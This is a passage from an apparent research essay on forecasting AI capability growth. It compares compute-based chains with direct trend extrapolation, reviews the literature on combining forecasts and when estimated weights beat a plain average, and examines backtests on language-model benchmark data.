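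Evidence on that assumption is mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, which would allow software to accelerate itself. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, the two were strong complements, so more labor without more compute achieves little. They could not determine from their data which version is right.

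### Shared and own errors

We can write each forecast's error, in log10 units, as a part that both share plus a part of its own:

chain error = shared part + chain's own part

trend error = shared part + trend's own part

Suppose these parts are independent and average zero. For illustration, let the shared part and the chain's own part each have a standard deviation of 0.25 (a typical miss by a factor of 1.8), and the trend's own part 0.15 (a factor of 1.4). Variances of independent parts add, so the chain's typical error is √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354 and the trend's is √(0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.292. The covariance of the two errors is the variance of the shared part, 0.0625, so their correlation is 0.0625 / (0.354 × 0.292), or about 0.61.

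The formula for optimal weights becomes simpler here, because the shared part cancels out of it:

weight on the trend = 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.74

where 0.25 is now the chain's own part. With this weight, the combined error is 0.281, against 0.292 for the trend alone. Equal weights give 0.289. The best possible combination therefore lowers the error by less than 4%, even though the forecaster knows all the variances exactly.

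Because the weights add up to one, the combined forecast keeps all of the shared error, whatever the weights are. In this example, its error can't fall below 0.25, even if the forecaster adds a hundred more forecasts with the same shared error. The gap between two forecasts doesn't reveal the shared error either, because subtracting one from the other cancels it, so they can agree exactly and both be wrong by a factor of two or more.

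Some mistakes affect both forecasts, but not equally. In this example, the chain's optimal weight would turn negative if a shared mistake moved the chain more than 1.36 times as far as the trend. This could happen if the chain leaves out a new stage of training whose effect is already partly reflected in the trend's recent data points.

### Where the shared part comes from

**Both forecasts use the same capability data, so they share its errors.** The trend-based forecast extrapolates past time horizons or ECI scores directly, while the compute-based forecast uses them to convert effective compute into capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting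 for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A constant error of this kind cancels if METR later measures the outcome on the same tasks. It reappears when the tasks change, or when someone uses the forecast to judge what AI can do on real work. A factor of 2.3 is 0.36 in log10 units, more than the whole shared part in the example above. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, that would change the shape of both the trend and the conversion link.

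Both forecasts draw on the same past period, when compute, algorithms and capability rose together, so it is hard to tell what caused what. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates of software progress may include gains that came from growing compute or were made possible by it.

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting what compute can explain, which ties the chain even more closely to the trend. Whitfill and colleagues did this with METR's horizons and got algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37). Ho and colleagues likewise estimated it from the scores that underlie ECI. A chain that uses such a figure reproduces the past trend by construction, so a good fit to the past is not evidence that it has the causes right.

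Neither forecast can include a training method that nobody has invented yet. The clearest example is the training behind the reasoning models of 2024. On most of the measures it tested, Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit better than a single line.

### Where the forecasts' own errors come from

A direct trend's own errors come from the choice of how much of the past to fit and from news it leaves out, such as a developer's plan to spend less. The chain's own errors come from the numbers a forecaster must estimate for its links. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to 10-fold a year for all stages of training combined. They also note that there is little reliable data on the training compute of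 models released since 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than eight in effective compute.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out while compute stays on trend. In the opening example, compute grew 4-fold a year, algorithms improved 2.5-fold and the horizon grew 6-fold. If algorithms had really improved 5-fold a year, effective compute would have grown 20-fold instead of 10-fold, but past horizons would still have grown 6-fold a year, and the forecast would still grow at that rate.

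The estimate of algorithmic progress starts to affect the forecast when compute growth slows. If compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the forecast horizon growth is 3.5-fold a year with 2.5-fold annual algorithmic improvement, and 4-fold with 5-fold improvement. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows along with compute, which lowers the forecast to 2.4-fold.

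Some forecasting chains stop at pretraining, so they can miss gains from later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, to compare progress and set shared safety standards. Critics objected that models with the same perplexity get more capable over time because the later stages of training improve.

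Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) estimates how fast ECI rises at a fixed perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted ECI as a linear function of log-perplexity and release date. The fit explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so the rise at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

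If perplexity stopped improving, a pretraining-only chain would forecast no progress, while these figures suggest that ECI would still rise by about 7 points a year. While perplexity keeps improving, the chain's error depends on how the forecaster fits the last link, which converts perplexity to ECI. If the forecaster fits it to models of different sizes released on the same date, the chain would miss about half of the frontier's growth. If the forecaster uses models released over several years instead, the forecaster would attribute the gains from later training to perplexity, and the forecast would look accurate until either pretraining or later training sped up or slowed down without the other.

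The release date in this regression is a proxy for everything except perplexity that changed over time, including reinforcement learning. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and other data, but is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. The result is even less certain to apply if developers agreed to cap perplexity and put all their effort into later training.

### Four situations

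| Situation | Compute-chain forecast | Direct trend forecast | Where the weight should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as before | Close to the trend, with some extra noise | Usually the more accurate of the two | Mostly to the trend, though it matters little |
| Compute growth slows | Closer, but too high if algorithms depend on compute | Too high, by more each year | To the chain, especially beyond two or three years |
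| A new training method arrives | Too low until the forecaster refits it | Too low at first, then catches up | To a recent trend for short forecasts |
| AI speeds up its own research | Too low unless it includes the feedback | Too low, by more each year | To a chain with feedback for long forecasts, if its strength is known |

When compute stays on trend, the two forecasts differ mainly because of noise in the compute-based forecast's extra steps. Averaging the forecasts can remove some of this noise, but the trend-based forecast alone doesn't contain it. This holds for forecasts of any length, though compute is less certain to stay on trend over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can't grow faster than the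 stock of chips indefinitely.

If compute growth slows, a direct trend will forecast too high until it includes enough slower data points. Whether the compute-based forecast is right depends on how much algorithmic progress needs growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvements it tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale, less than tenfold in total. Much larger gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If most progress depends on compute in this way, a compute-based forecast that slows compute but leaves algorithmic progress unchanged will also be too high.

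*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the bias is small in practice. In Davidson's invented example, a developer trains with three times as much compute as the year before and finds that its new algorithms are about 3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient. The bias is much larger when researchers compare algorithms across many years of growing compute, as studies of published models do. Davidson thinks AI companies measure progress every few months, but they don't publish the figures, so outside forecasters have to use the more biased estimates from published models.

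When a new training method arrives, both forecasts are too low at first, so no weighted average of them will correct the error. The trend-based forecast recovers sooner because it includes new models' results directly. The compute-based forecast needs a new estimate of how compute turns into capability, and perhaps a separate step for compute used in reinforcement learning. For forecasts of a few months to a year, a trend fitted to recent models should therefore get most of the weight. Over several years, the choice of trend depends on whether the method keeps producing gains or gives a single boost while developers scale it up. After a single boost, the recent trend would be too high, and an older, slower one might do better.

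**AI speeding up its own research.** Here capability feeds back into algorithmic progress, so growth itself accelerates. A straight line on a log scale falls further behind each year, and so does the chain of Whitfill and colleagues, which has no such feedback. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute:

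return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. They took both to be threefold a year, which makes the return 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a rise of 16 ECI points, which comes to 9% a point. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point is increasing.

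This result is sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the least certain number in the chain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the engineers' reports. A chain with feedback can forecast an acceleration before it appears in the data, which a direct trend can't do, but with inputs this uncertain it could also forecast one that never happens.

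When AI progress speeds up, it can be hard to tell at the time whether the cause is a new method or AI accelerating its own development. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the increase, with some doubt, to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

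The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from reinforcement learning later. A faster straight line and an accelerating curve look much alike over a year, so both explanations fit the data, but they lead to different forecasts for 2028.

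### Weights for short and long forecasts

A forecaster can't know in advance which situation will apply, but some take time to matter. To illustrate, suppose each forecast's own error in the earlier example, 0.25 for the chain and 0.15 for the trend, is for a forecast one year ahead. Assume the chain's errors are independent from year to year, so they partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the forecast length. Assume also that the trend's error comes from a lasting change in compute growth, so it grows in proportion to the forecast length.

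| Years ahead | Chain's own error | Trend's own error | Optimal weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The trend deserves most of the weight for forecasts a year ahead, but the compute-based chain deserves more from just under three years. This shift depends on the chain's errors from different years canceling. If the forecaster misjudges future compute growth by the same amount every year, the chain's error, like the trend's, grows in proportion to the forecast's length, and the trend's optimal weight stays at 0.74 at every length. A forecaster therefore has reason to favor the chain at long range if the compute forecast draws on firm information about future spending or chip supply, but not if it merely extends past compute growth.

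We can't tell from the AI record so far how much that information improves forecasts. Compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so forecasts from a chain and a trend fitted to the same data would have differed by little more than estimation noise. Weights estimated from those years would favor the trend, because the chain's extra links added noise and there was almost never a change in compute growth for them to pick up. Those weights would be poorly suited to a 2030 forecast if compute growth slows in 2028.

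## What forecasting records in other fields show about choosing weights

Economists, meteorologists and business forecasters have compared ways of weighting forecasts since the 1960s, usually with far more past errors to learn from than AI forecasters have. Their most consistent finding is that a plain average does about as well as weights estimated from past errors, and often better. This is odd because anyone estimating weights could choose equal ones. Wang and colleagues credit Stock and Watson with naming this result the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004.

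### Five decades of comparisons

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and found that the plain average was the best or nearly the best method in many of them. In one, a 1982 competition on 1,001 economic series, the plain average beat the other combination the organizers tried. In another, a 1974 study by Newbold and Granger, weights based on estimated correlations did poorly. Winkler and Makridakis confirmed that result in 1983 on the competition's data.

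One objection to combining forecasts, which Clemen also discussed, is that if two models together forecast better than either one, someone should be able to build a single model that uses the information in both. In practice, more elaborate models often forecast no better than simple ones, so forecasters have kept averaging.

Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, collected 30 comparisons between an equal-weight average and the forecasts that went into it. In all 30, the average had a smaller error than the typical component forecast, by 3% to 24%, with a mean of 12.5%. These figures don't show that the average beat the best component.

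Two of the 30 comparisons paired an econometric model with an extrapolation, so they most closely resemble combining a compute chain with a direct trend. In the first, Vandome forecast ten British economic variables for two quarters of 1961. The econometric model was off by 6.25% on average, the extrapolation by 5.05% and their average by 5.08%. Averaging cut the typical error (the mean of the two methods' errors) by 10% but did no better than the extrapolation alone. In the second, Armstrong "forecast" past camera sales in 17 countries over six years, and averaging lowered the typical error only from 33% to 31.6%.

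Averaging usually helps more when the forecasts come from different methods. In Lobo and Nair's study of quarterly earnings at 96 firms, averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations by 2.1%, and averaging an analyst's forecast with an extrapolation by 5.2%. Armstrong could not find the same pattern when comparing different studies, probably because they differed in many other ways.

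The gain from combining forecasts may also grow with the forecast horizon. On 617 monthly series, averaging two extrapolations reduced the error by 4.1% nine months ahead and by 10.1% eighteen months ahead. Forecasting the spread of a technology is much like extending an AI trend, and Meade and Islam tested seven growth curves on 47 data sets of this kind. In 77% of cases, their combined forecast was more accurate than the curve that best fitted the past data.

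Some of the largest gains from combining forecasts have come in elections. In *Combining forecasts*, Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) combined several kinds of forecast for six elections and lowered the error by 16% to 59% compared with the individual forecasts. The gains were larger when they used more forecasts and more varied methods and data.

None of these gains required estimated weights. *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) tested combinations of forecasts from up to 73 economic indicators per country, using data from 1959 to 1999. Forecasts from single indicators were unreliable and on average did worse than a simple model based on past growth, but combinations of them often beat that model. The combinations that reacted least to recent accuracy did best. An indicator that had worked well for a few years often stopped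 working, so a rule that rewarded recent accuracy gave it more weight too late.

Genre and colleagues reached a similar result in 2013 with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few of the methods they tried beat the plain average for economic growth and unemployment, according to Wang and colleagues. The tuned limit on negative weights described earlier did beat the plain average on the same survey.

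In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, most of the leading methods combined models. A plain average of several models came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall. The method that came second learned to weight nine models based on 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. It could learn those weights because it had a huge number of other series to train on.

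### Cases where estimated weights won

Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the plain average. Armstrong reports several more cases:

| Forecast | Result with equal weights | Result with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings | 56% average error | 52.8% average error |
| Runoff from rainfall in 11 regions | 9.4% reduction in error | 14.6% reduction in error |
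| Wind and rain one to three days ahead | Less accurate | More accurate |

Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, and the physics doesn't change between forecasts. In earnings forecasting, analysts had a well-documented advantage over extrapolations (17 comparisons in 14 studies), so there was good reason to expect unequal weights to help.

Rankings of economic forecasters are much less stable. Among 12 American forecasting services, those that did best in 1971 tended to do worse in 1972. Estimated weights are useful only if the forecasts differ in accuracy and the difference lasts.

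### Where the extra error comes from

*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, explains why estimated weights can do worse than equal ones. The standard formula for a combination's error treats the weights as fixed. But estimated weights depend on past errors, so a different history would have produced different weights.

In the simplest case, the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts. The MSE of the combination then rises by

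variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

Equal weights avoid the sampling error that comes from estimating weights from data. An estimated weight may also be correlated with the forecasts if both come from the same data, and the combined forecast can then be biased even if neither individual forecast is.

Smith and Wallis had shown the effect in simulations in 2009. They concluded that the plain average should usually beat estimated weights when the optimal weights are close to equal. They advised anyone estimating weights to use only the size of each forecast's errors and ignore the correlation between different forecasts' errors. In one well-known example of the puzzle, they found that the plain average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

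Comparisons of forecasting methods can be unreliable when they use few outcomes. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated a series and averaged two forecasts from models they knew to be wrong. When they tested on only five outcomes, this average appeared to beat the true model in more than 40% of runs. Someone who compares weighting rules on five years of AI data could easily choose the wrong one.

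### How many past errors are enough

Estimating one weight from T independent past errors raises the mean squared error (MSE) by about V/T, where V is the MSE with the optimal weight. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) uses the general version, in which combining m forecasts requires m − 1 weights and estimating them raises the MSE by V(m − 1)/T. Estimated weights are more accurate than equal weights only if this increase is smaller than the reduction in MSE from moving from equal to optimal weights.

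Take the earlier example with typical errors of 0.3 and 0.4 (in log10 units) and an error correlation of 0.5. The optimal weights give an MSE of 0.0831 and equal weights give 0.0925, so the most that better weights can save is 0.0094. The cost of estimation falls below that when

0.0831 / T < 0.0094

which requires about 9 past errors. If the typical errors are 0.3 and 0.35 and the correlation is 0.7, the possible saving is only 0.0040, and it takes about 21.

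For two unbiased forecasts, the algebra simplifies to

break-even T = 4k²(1 − r²) / (k² − 1)²

where k is the weaker forecast's typical error divided by the better one's, and r is the error correlation.

| k | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 110 | 82 | 56 |
| 1.17 | 42 | 31 | 21 |
| 1.33 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.50 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

When two forecasts are nearly equally accurate, finding the best weights takes a very long record and improves the combined forecast very little. The record needed gets shorter as the correlation between the forecasts' errors rises because, for a given k, the best weights move further from equality.

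The rule's estimate is slightly too low for short records. If the errors follow a bell curve, the exact value is V/(T − 2), which adds two to every number in the table.

Year-ahead forecasts of AI capability since 2019 would give about seven errors from periods that don't overlap, and two-year forecasts would give three. Making a year-ahead forecast every month would give more errors, but consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so their errors contain mostly the same information.

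With seven errors, the estimate is very imprecise. In the first example, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.77, and the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.36. The estimate would be above 1 nearly one time in four, giving the other forecast a negative weight. Even choosing the forecast with the smaller past error would pick the weaker one about one time in five in the first example and nearly three times in ten in the second.

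### Shared errors make the wait longer

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, gives another reason why estimating weights seldom helps. An error shared by all the forecasts does not change the optimal weights or how much they could reduce error, but it makes past errors noisier, so the estimated weights are less accurate.

The example in the previous section had a shared error of 0.25, a chain error of 0.25 and a trend error of 0.15. A forecaster would need about 17 past errors before estimating the weights was worthwhile. They would need only 4 if there were no shared error, and 57 if the shared error were 0.5. A new training method that nobody expected therefore makes it harder to learn which forecast to trust, even if it affects both equally.

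In a simulation with three forecasts, Elliott set the optimal weights at 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the shared error was small, the plain average had a mean squared error 26% higher than the combination with estimated weights. When the shared error was four times as large, the plain average was slightly better, although a statistical test still rejected equal weights in 36% of runs. A forecaster can therefore have good evidence that the optimal weights are unequal and still get a lower error from the plain average.

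Elliott and Liao took American forecasts of economic growth from 1968 to 2019 and formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 forecast quarters in common. In about half of the groups, the plain average of the three forecasts was more accurate than an average with estimated weights, when both were tested on data not used to estimate the weights.

They also looked for conditions in which estimating the weights should work. In simulations with four equally accurate forecasts and 100 past errors, estimated weights had an MSE of 1.56 and the plain average 1.53 when the optimal weights were all positive. When the optimal weights could also be negative, estimated weights had the lower MSE, at 1.52 against 1.58. Estimated weights can therefore do well, at least with that many past errors.

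### Rules between equal and estimated weights

One way to make partial use of past accuracy is to shrink the estimated weights toward equality. Armstrong suggests averaging the estimated weights with equal weights, so an estimated weight of 0.77 becomes 0.635. This halves the sampling error in the weight, which cuts the squared error it adds to the combined forecast to a quarter. By the V/T rule, the averaged weights should beat equal weights after a third as many past errors as fully estimated weights need, or about 3 and 7 in the two examples instead of 9 and 21.

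Another option is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its past MSE, as Smith and Wallis advise. These weights can't be negative, and they vary less from one record to another.

The next table compares these rules when a forecaster has seven past errors. The last column uses the example with a shared error. The figures for inverse-MSE weights are approximate.

| Rule | RMSE, errors 0.3 and 0.4, r = 0.5 | RMSE, errors 0.3 and 0.35, r = 0.7 | RMSE, errors 0.29 and 0.35, r = 0.61 |
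|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, if known | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.281 |
| Better forecast alone, if known | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| Equal weights | 0.304 | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| Fully estimated weights | 0.316 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Halfway between estimated and equal | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.288 |

Full estimation performs worst in every column. The other rules perform so similarly that the choice between them hardly matters, and even the optimal weights would improve on equal weights by only 2% to 5%.

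Forbidding negative weights also helps. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which regressions with this restriction were at least as accurate as the plain average and more accurate than other regressions. When there are at least five forecasts, Armstrong recommends dropping the highest and lowest, though few people had tested this.

Another common remedy is to leave out forecasts known to be poor. Lichtendahl and Winkler, for example, remove any model that does worse than a simple benchmark, then remove pairs whose errors are highly correlated. But a poor record does not always justify excluding a model permanently, because a model that added nothing in the past can become the better one after a trend breaks.

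Elliott and Liao show when dropping forecasts helps most. In one simulation, two of eight forecasts had independent errors and the other six were almost copies of one another. Averaging all eight gave a mean squared error of 1.74, using estimated weights gave 1.61, and searching for the best subset and averaging it gave 1.53.

An AI forecaster could face the same problem with six trend lines, fitted to slightly different periods, and one compute-chain forecast. A plain average of all seven would give the trend a weight of 6/7 just because trend lines are easy to add. The forecaster can avoid this by averaging the trend lines first and then combining the result with the compute-chain forecast.

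### Pools of economic models

Some economists combine whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of distributions. For example, if one model gives a recession a probability of 20% and another gives it 40%, their equal-weight pool gives 30%. The pool is wider than the individual distributions when their centers differ. If two forecasts have the same variance, the variance of their equal-weight pool is larger by a quarter of the squared gap between their centers. For the 2028 forecasts, this adds the same 0.051 as before, so if each distribution had a standard deviation of 0.30 in log10 units, the pool's standard deviation would be 0.38.

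Wang and colleagues point out that this can make the pool too uncertain if the individual forecasts already have the right width. If those forecasts are overconfident, the extra width can correct for this.

Amisano and Geweke (2017), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, pooled three very different models of the American economy. One based its forecasts on assumptions about how households and firms behave, another extrapolated from past relationships among economic variables, and the third summarized many variables with a few common factors. For each quarter from 1966 to 2011, they checked how much probability each forecast had given to what happened.

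An equal-weight pool of three models did clearly better than the individual models. It also did better than Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging tends to put nearly all the weight on a single model, even if every model is wrong.

Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, found a case where changing the weights helped. They pooled two similar models of output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. Only one included financial frictions, which make it harder for firms to borrow. That model forecast better than the other when financial markets were in trouble and worse in calm periods.

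One method for combining forecasts assumed that the best weight changes gradually and updated it as new outcomes arrived. During the financial crisis, it shifted weight toward a model with financial frictions early enough to beat equal weights, fixed estimated weights and Bayesian model averaging.

A compute chain could likewise become the better forecast if growth in compute slows. But the economists had new data every quarter and a record that included earlier periods of financial stress, while AI forecasters have only a few yearly outcomes. Much of the slowdown could already have happened by the time a similar method gave more weight to the compute chain.

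### Using this record for two AI forecasts

The sample-size calculation applies to AI because it depends only on the forecasts' errors and the correlation between them. Seven yearly outcomes are too few to rely on fully estimated weights unless one forecast is much more accurate than the other.

The average gains are harder to apply to AI forecasts. Armstrong's 12.5% is the improvement over a typical component, and it comes from comparisons that often combined four or more forecasts, mostly for one period ahead. The two pairs of econometric and extrapolation forecasts, which gained 10% and 4%, are a closer match, but two pairs are very little evidence. If the AI forecasts share more of their error than those pairs did, the gain could be even smaller.

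AI forecasters can't copy the M4 method that learned its weights from thousands of other series. They could pool errors from many benchmarks, but the same models and the same growth in compute drive most of those scores. A surprise in 2024 would appear in dozens of benchmarks but count as roughly one new error, so extra benchmarks add much less evidence for choosing weights than their number suggests.

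A forecaster can still have reasons other than past errors to use unequal weights. Armstrong recommends unequal weights when people know the situation well, preferably with several of them choosing weights independently. Firm information about chip supply, as in the previous section, is one such reason.

The weight doesn't need to be precise. In the first example, where the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.77, any weight between 0.5 and 1 beats equal weights. In the other two, the upper limit of this range is 0.97 or higher. A forecaster who is confident about which forecast is better can therefore give it a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 without knowing the optimal weight. If that judgment is wrong and the weaker forecast gets 0.6, the RMSE in the first example rises from 0.304 to 0.317, about the same as with weights estimated from seven errors.

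## Backtests of compute-based and date-based forecasts on AI data

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of compute-based and date-based forecasts on AI data. It backtests six methods on 38 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran thousands of models through the same six benchmarks. These cover instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

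### Six methods on the same scores

Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from one input x, which is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its pretraining compute:

score = σ(a + b × x)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for ECI. The other four methods take two steps. They predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score:

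capability = c + d × x

score = σ(a + b × capability)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two options for the general measure. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The other was the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that this component explains about 80% of the variation.

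The backtest used an expanding window. It fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted newer ones, added those to the training data and repeated. These are the RMSEs for frontier models, on a scale where 0.1 is ten percentage points:

| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

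Compute and date were about equally good for direct forecasts, but date was clearly better in forecasts that used an intermediate measure. This is probably because a release date reflects everything that improves over time, including algorithms and the later stages of training, and not just pretraining compute. The difference is largest for Elo, which depends heavily on how well developers have trained a model to give answers that people like, so a large older model can easily have a lower rating than a smaller new one.

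The intermediate measure also improves the date-based forecast. Frontier capability rises roughly in a straight line over time, while the score on a single benchmark follows an S-curve, which is hard to fit before scores start to climb steeply. Using the first principal component as the intermediate measure cut the date-based forecast's error by a third, but the compute-based forecast's error by only an eighth.

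The compute-based methods all differ from a full compute-chain forecast in two ways. They used the later models' actual compute, which made their task easier because a real forecaster would have had to project it. They also had no separate factor for better algorithms, which made the task harder. Their errors could therefore be larger or smaller than those of a full chain.

The ranking is also noisy, because few of the 38 models were at the frontier and a model's scores on six benchmarks are not independent. In a standard test comparing two sets of errors on the same outcomes, the difference between 0.082 and 0.105 would need about 50 independent errors to be significant at the 5% level if the correlation between the two sets is 0.5, or about 16 if it is 0.9. The difference between 0.119 and 0.125 would need about 300 even with a correlation of 0.9.

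### What an average would have done

Pimpale and colleagues didn't score any combination of their methods. The RMSEs still show how low the error correlation would have to be for an equal-weight average to beat the better forecast. Rearranging the earlier condition gives

r < (3 − k²) / 2k

where k is the larger RMSE divided by the smaller one.

| Forecasts to average | Average is better if r is below | RMSE of average at r = 0.5 | RMSE of average at r = 0.8 |
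|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from compute (0.119) and date (0.125) | 0.90 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Through the principal component, from compute (0.105) and date (0.082) | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| Through Elo, from compute (0.197) and date (0.095) | −0.31 | 0.129 | 0.139 |
| Compute through the principal component (0.105), date through Elo (0.095) | 0.80 | 0.087 | 0.095 |

Averaging the two direct forecasts would probably have reduced the error, because they were almost equally accurate. An average of the two Elo forecasts would almost certainly have been less accurate than the date-based one alone.

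The pair that uses the principal component is harder to judge. Both forecasts convert the same capability measure into benchmark scores, so any error in that conversion affects both, and a correlation above 0.53 between their errors is quite plausible. The last pair uses two different intermediate measures and could share less error.

The paper doesn't report these correlations, but its analysis code and the leaderboard scores are public, so it should be possible to compute them. An RMSE includes bias, so the calculation should use the raw errors, without subtracting each method's average error. Two methods that both usually forecast too low then count as correlated even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

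### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future performance on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software projects), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert's). They used release date and Elo, partly because both are public for most frontier models, while compute often isn't. Some forecasts assumed a simple set of tools around the model, and others assumed the best tools available.

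| Benchmark and tools | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | 82% at most | up to 27 points too low |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench, simple | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The outcome for SWE-bench Verified with simple tools comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), which reports an official run that gave every model the same basic agent. Pimpale and colleagues used a different agent, but the 23-point miss is probably too large for that difference to explain. The other outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The Cybench result is the best anyone had reported, so it is only an upper limit for simple tools.

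The RE-Bench result is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Even if the model had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind singled out two tasks on which the model had improved most over its predecessors. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, so the result came about a year early but within that very wide interval.

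Except for SWE-bench Verified with the best tools, these misses are in the direction the authors expected. Some authors thought the forecasts were too conservative because they had fitted the curves almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models. We can't tell from these misses whether compute-based forecasts would have done better, because the paper made none for these benchmarks.

We can, however, compare the forecasts with human ones. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. On all three, the survey median and the date-based forecast (with the best tools where there was a choice) missed in the same direction, even though they came from very different methods. Their average would therefore have been less accurate than the better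 of the two forecasts on each benchmark. Three benchmarks in a single year are little evidence, however.

### Backtests that use only compute

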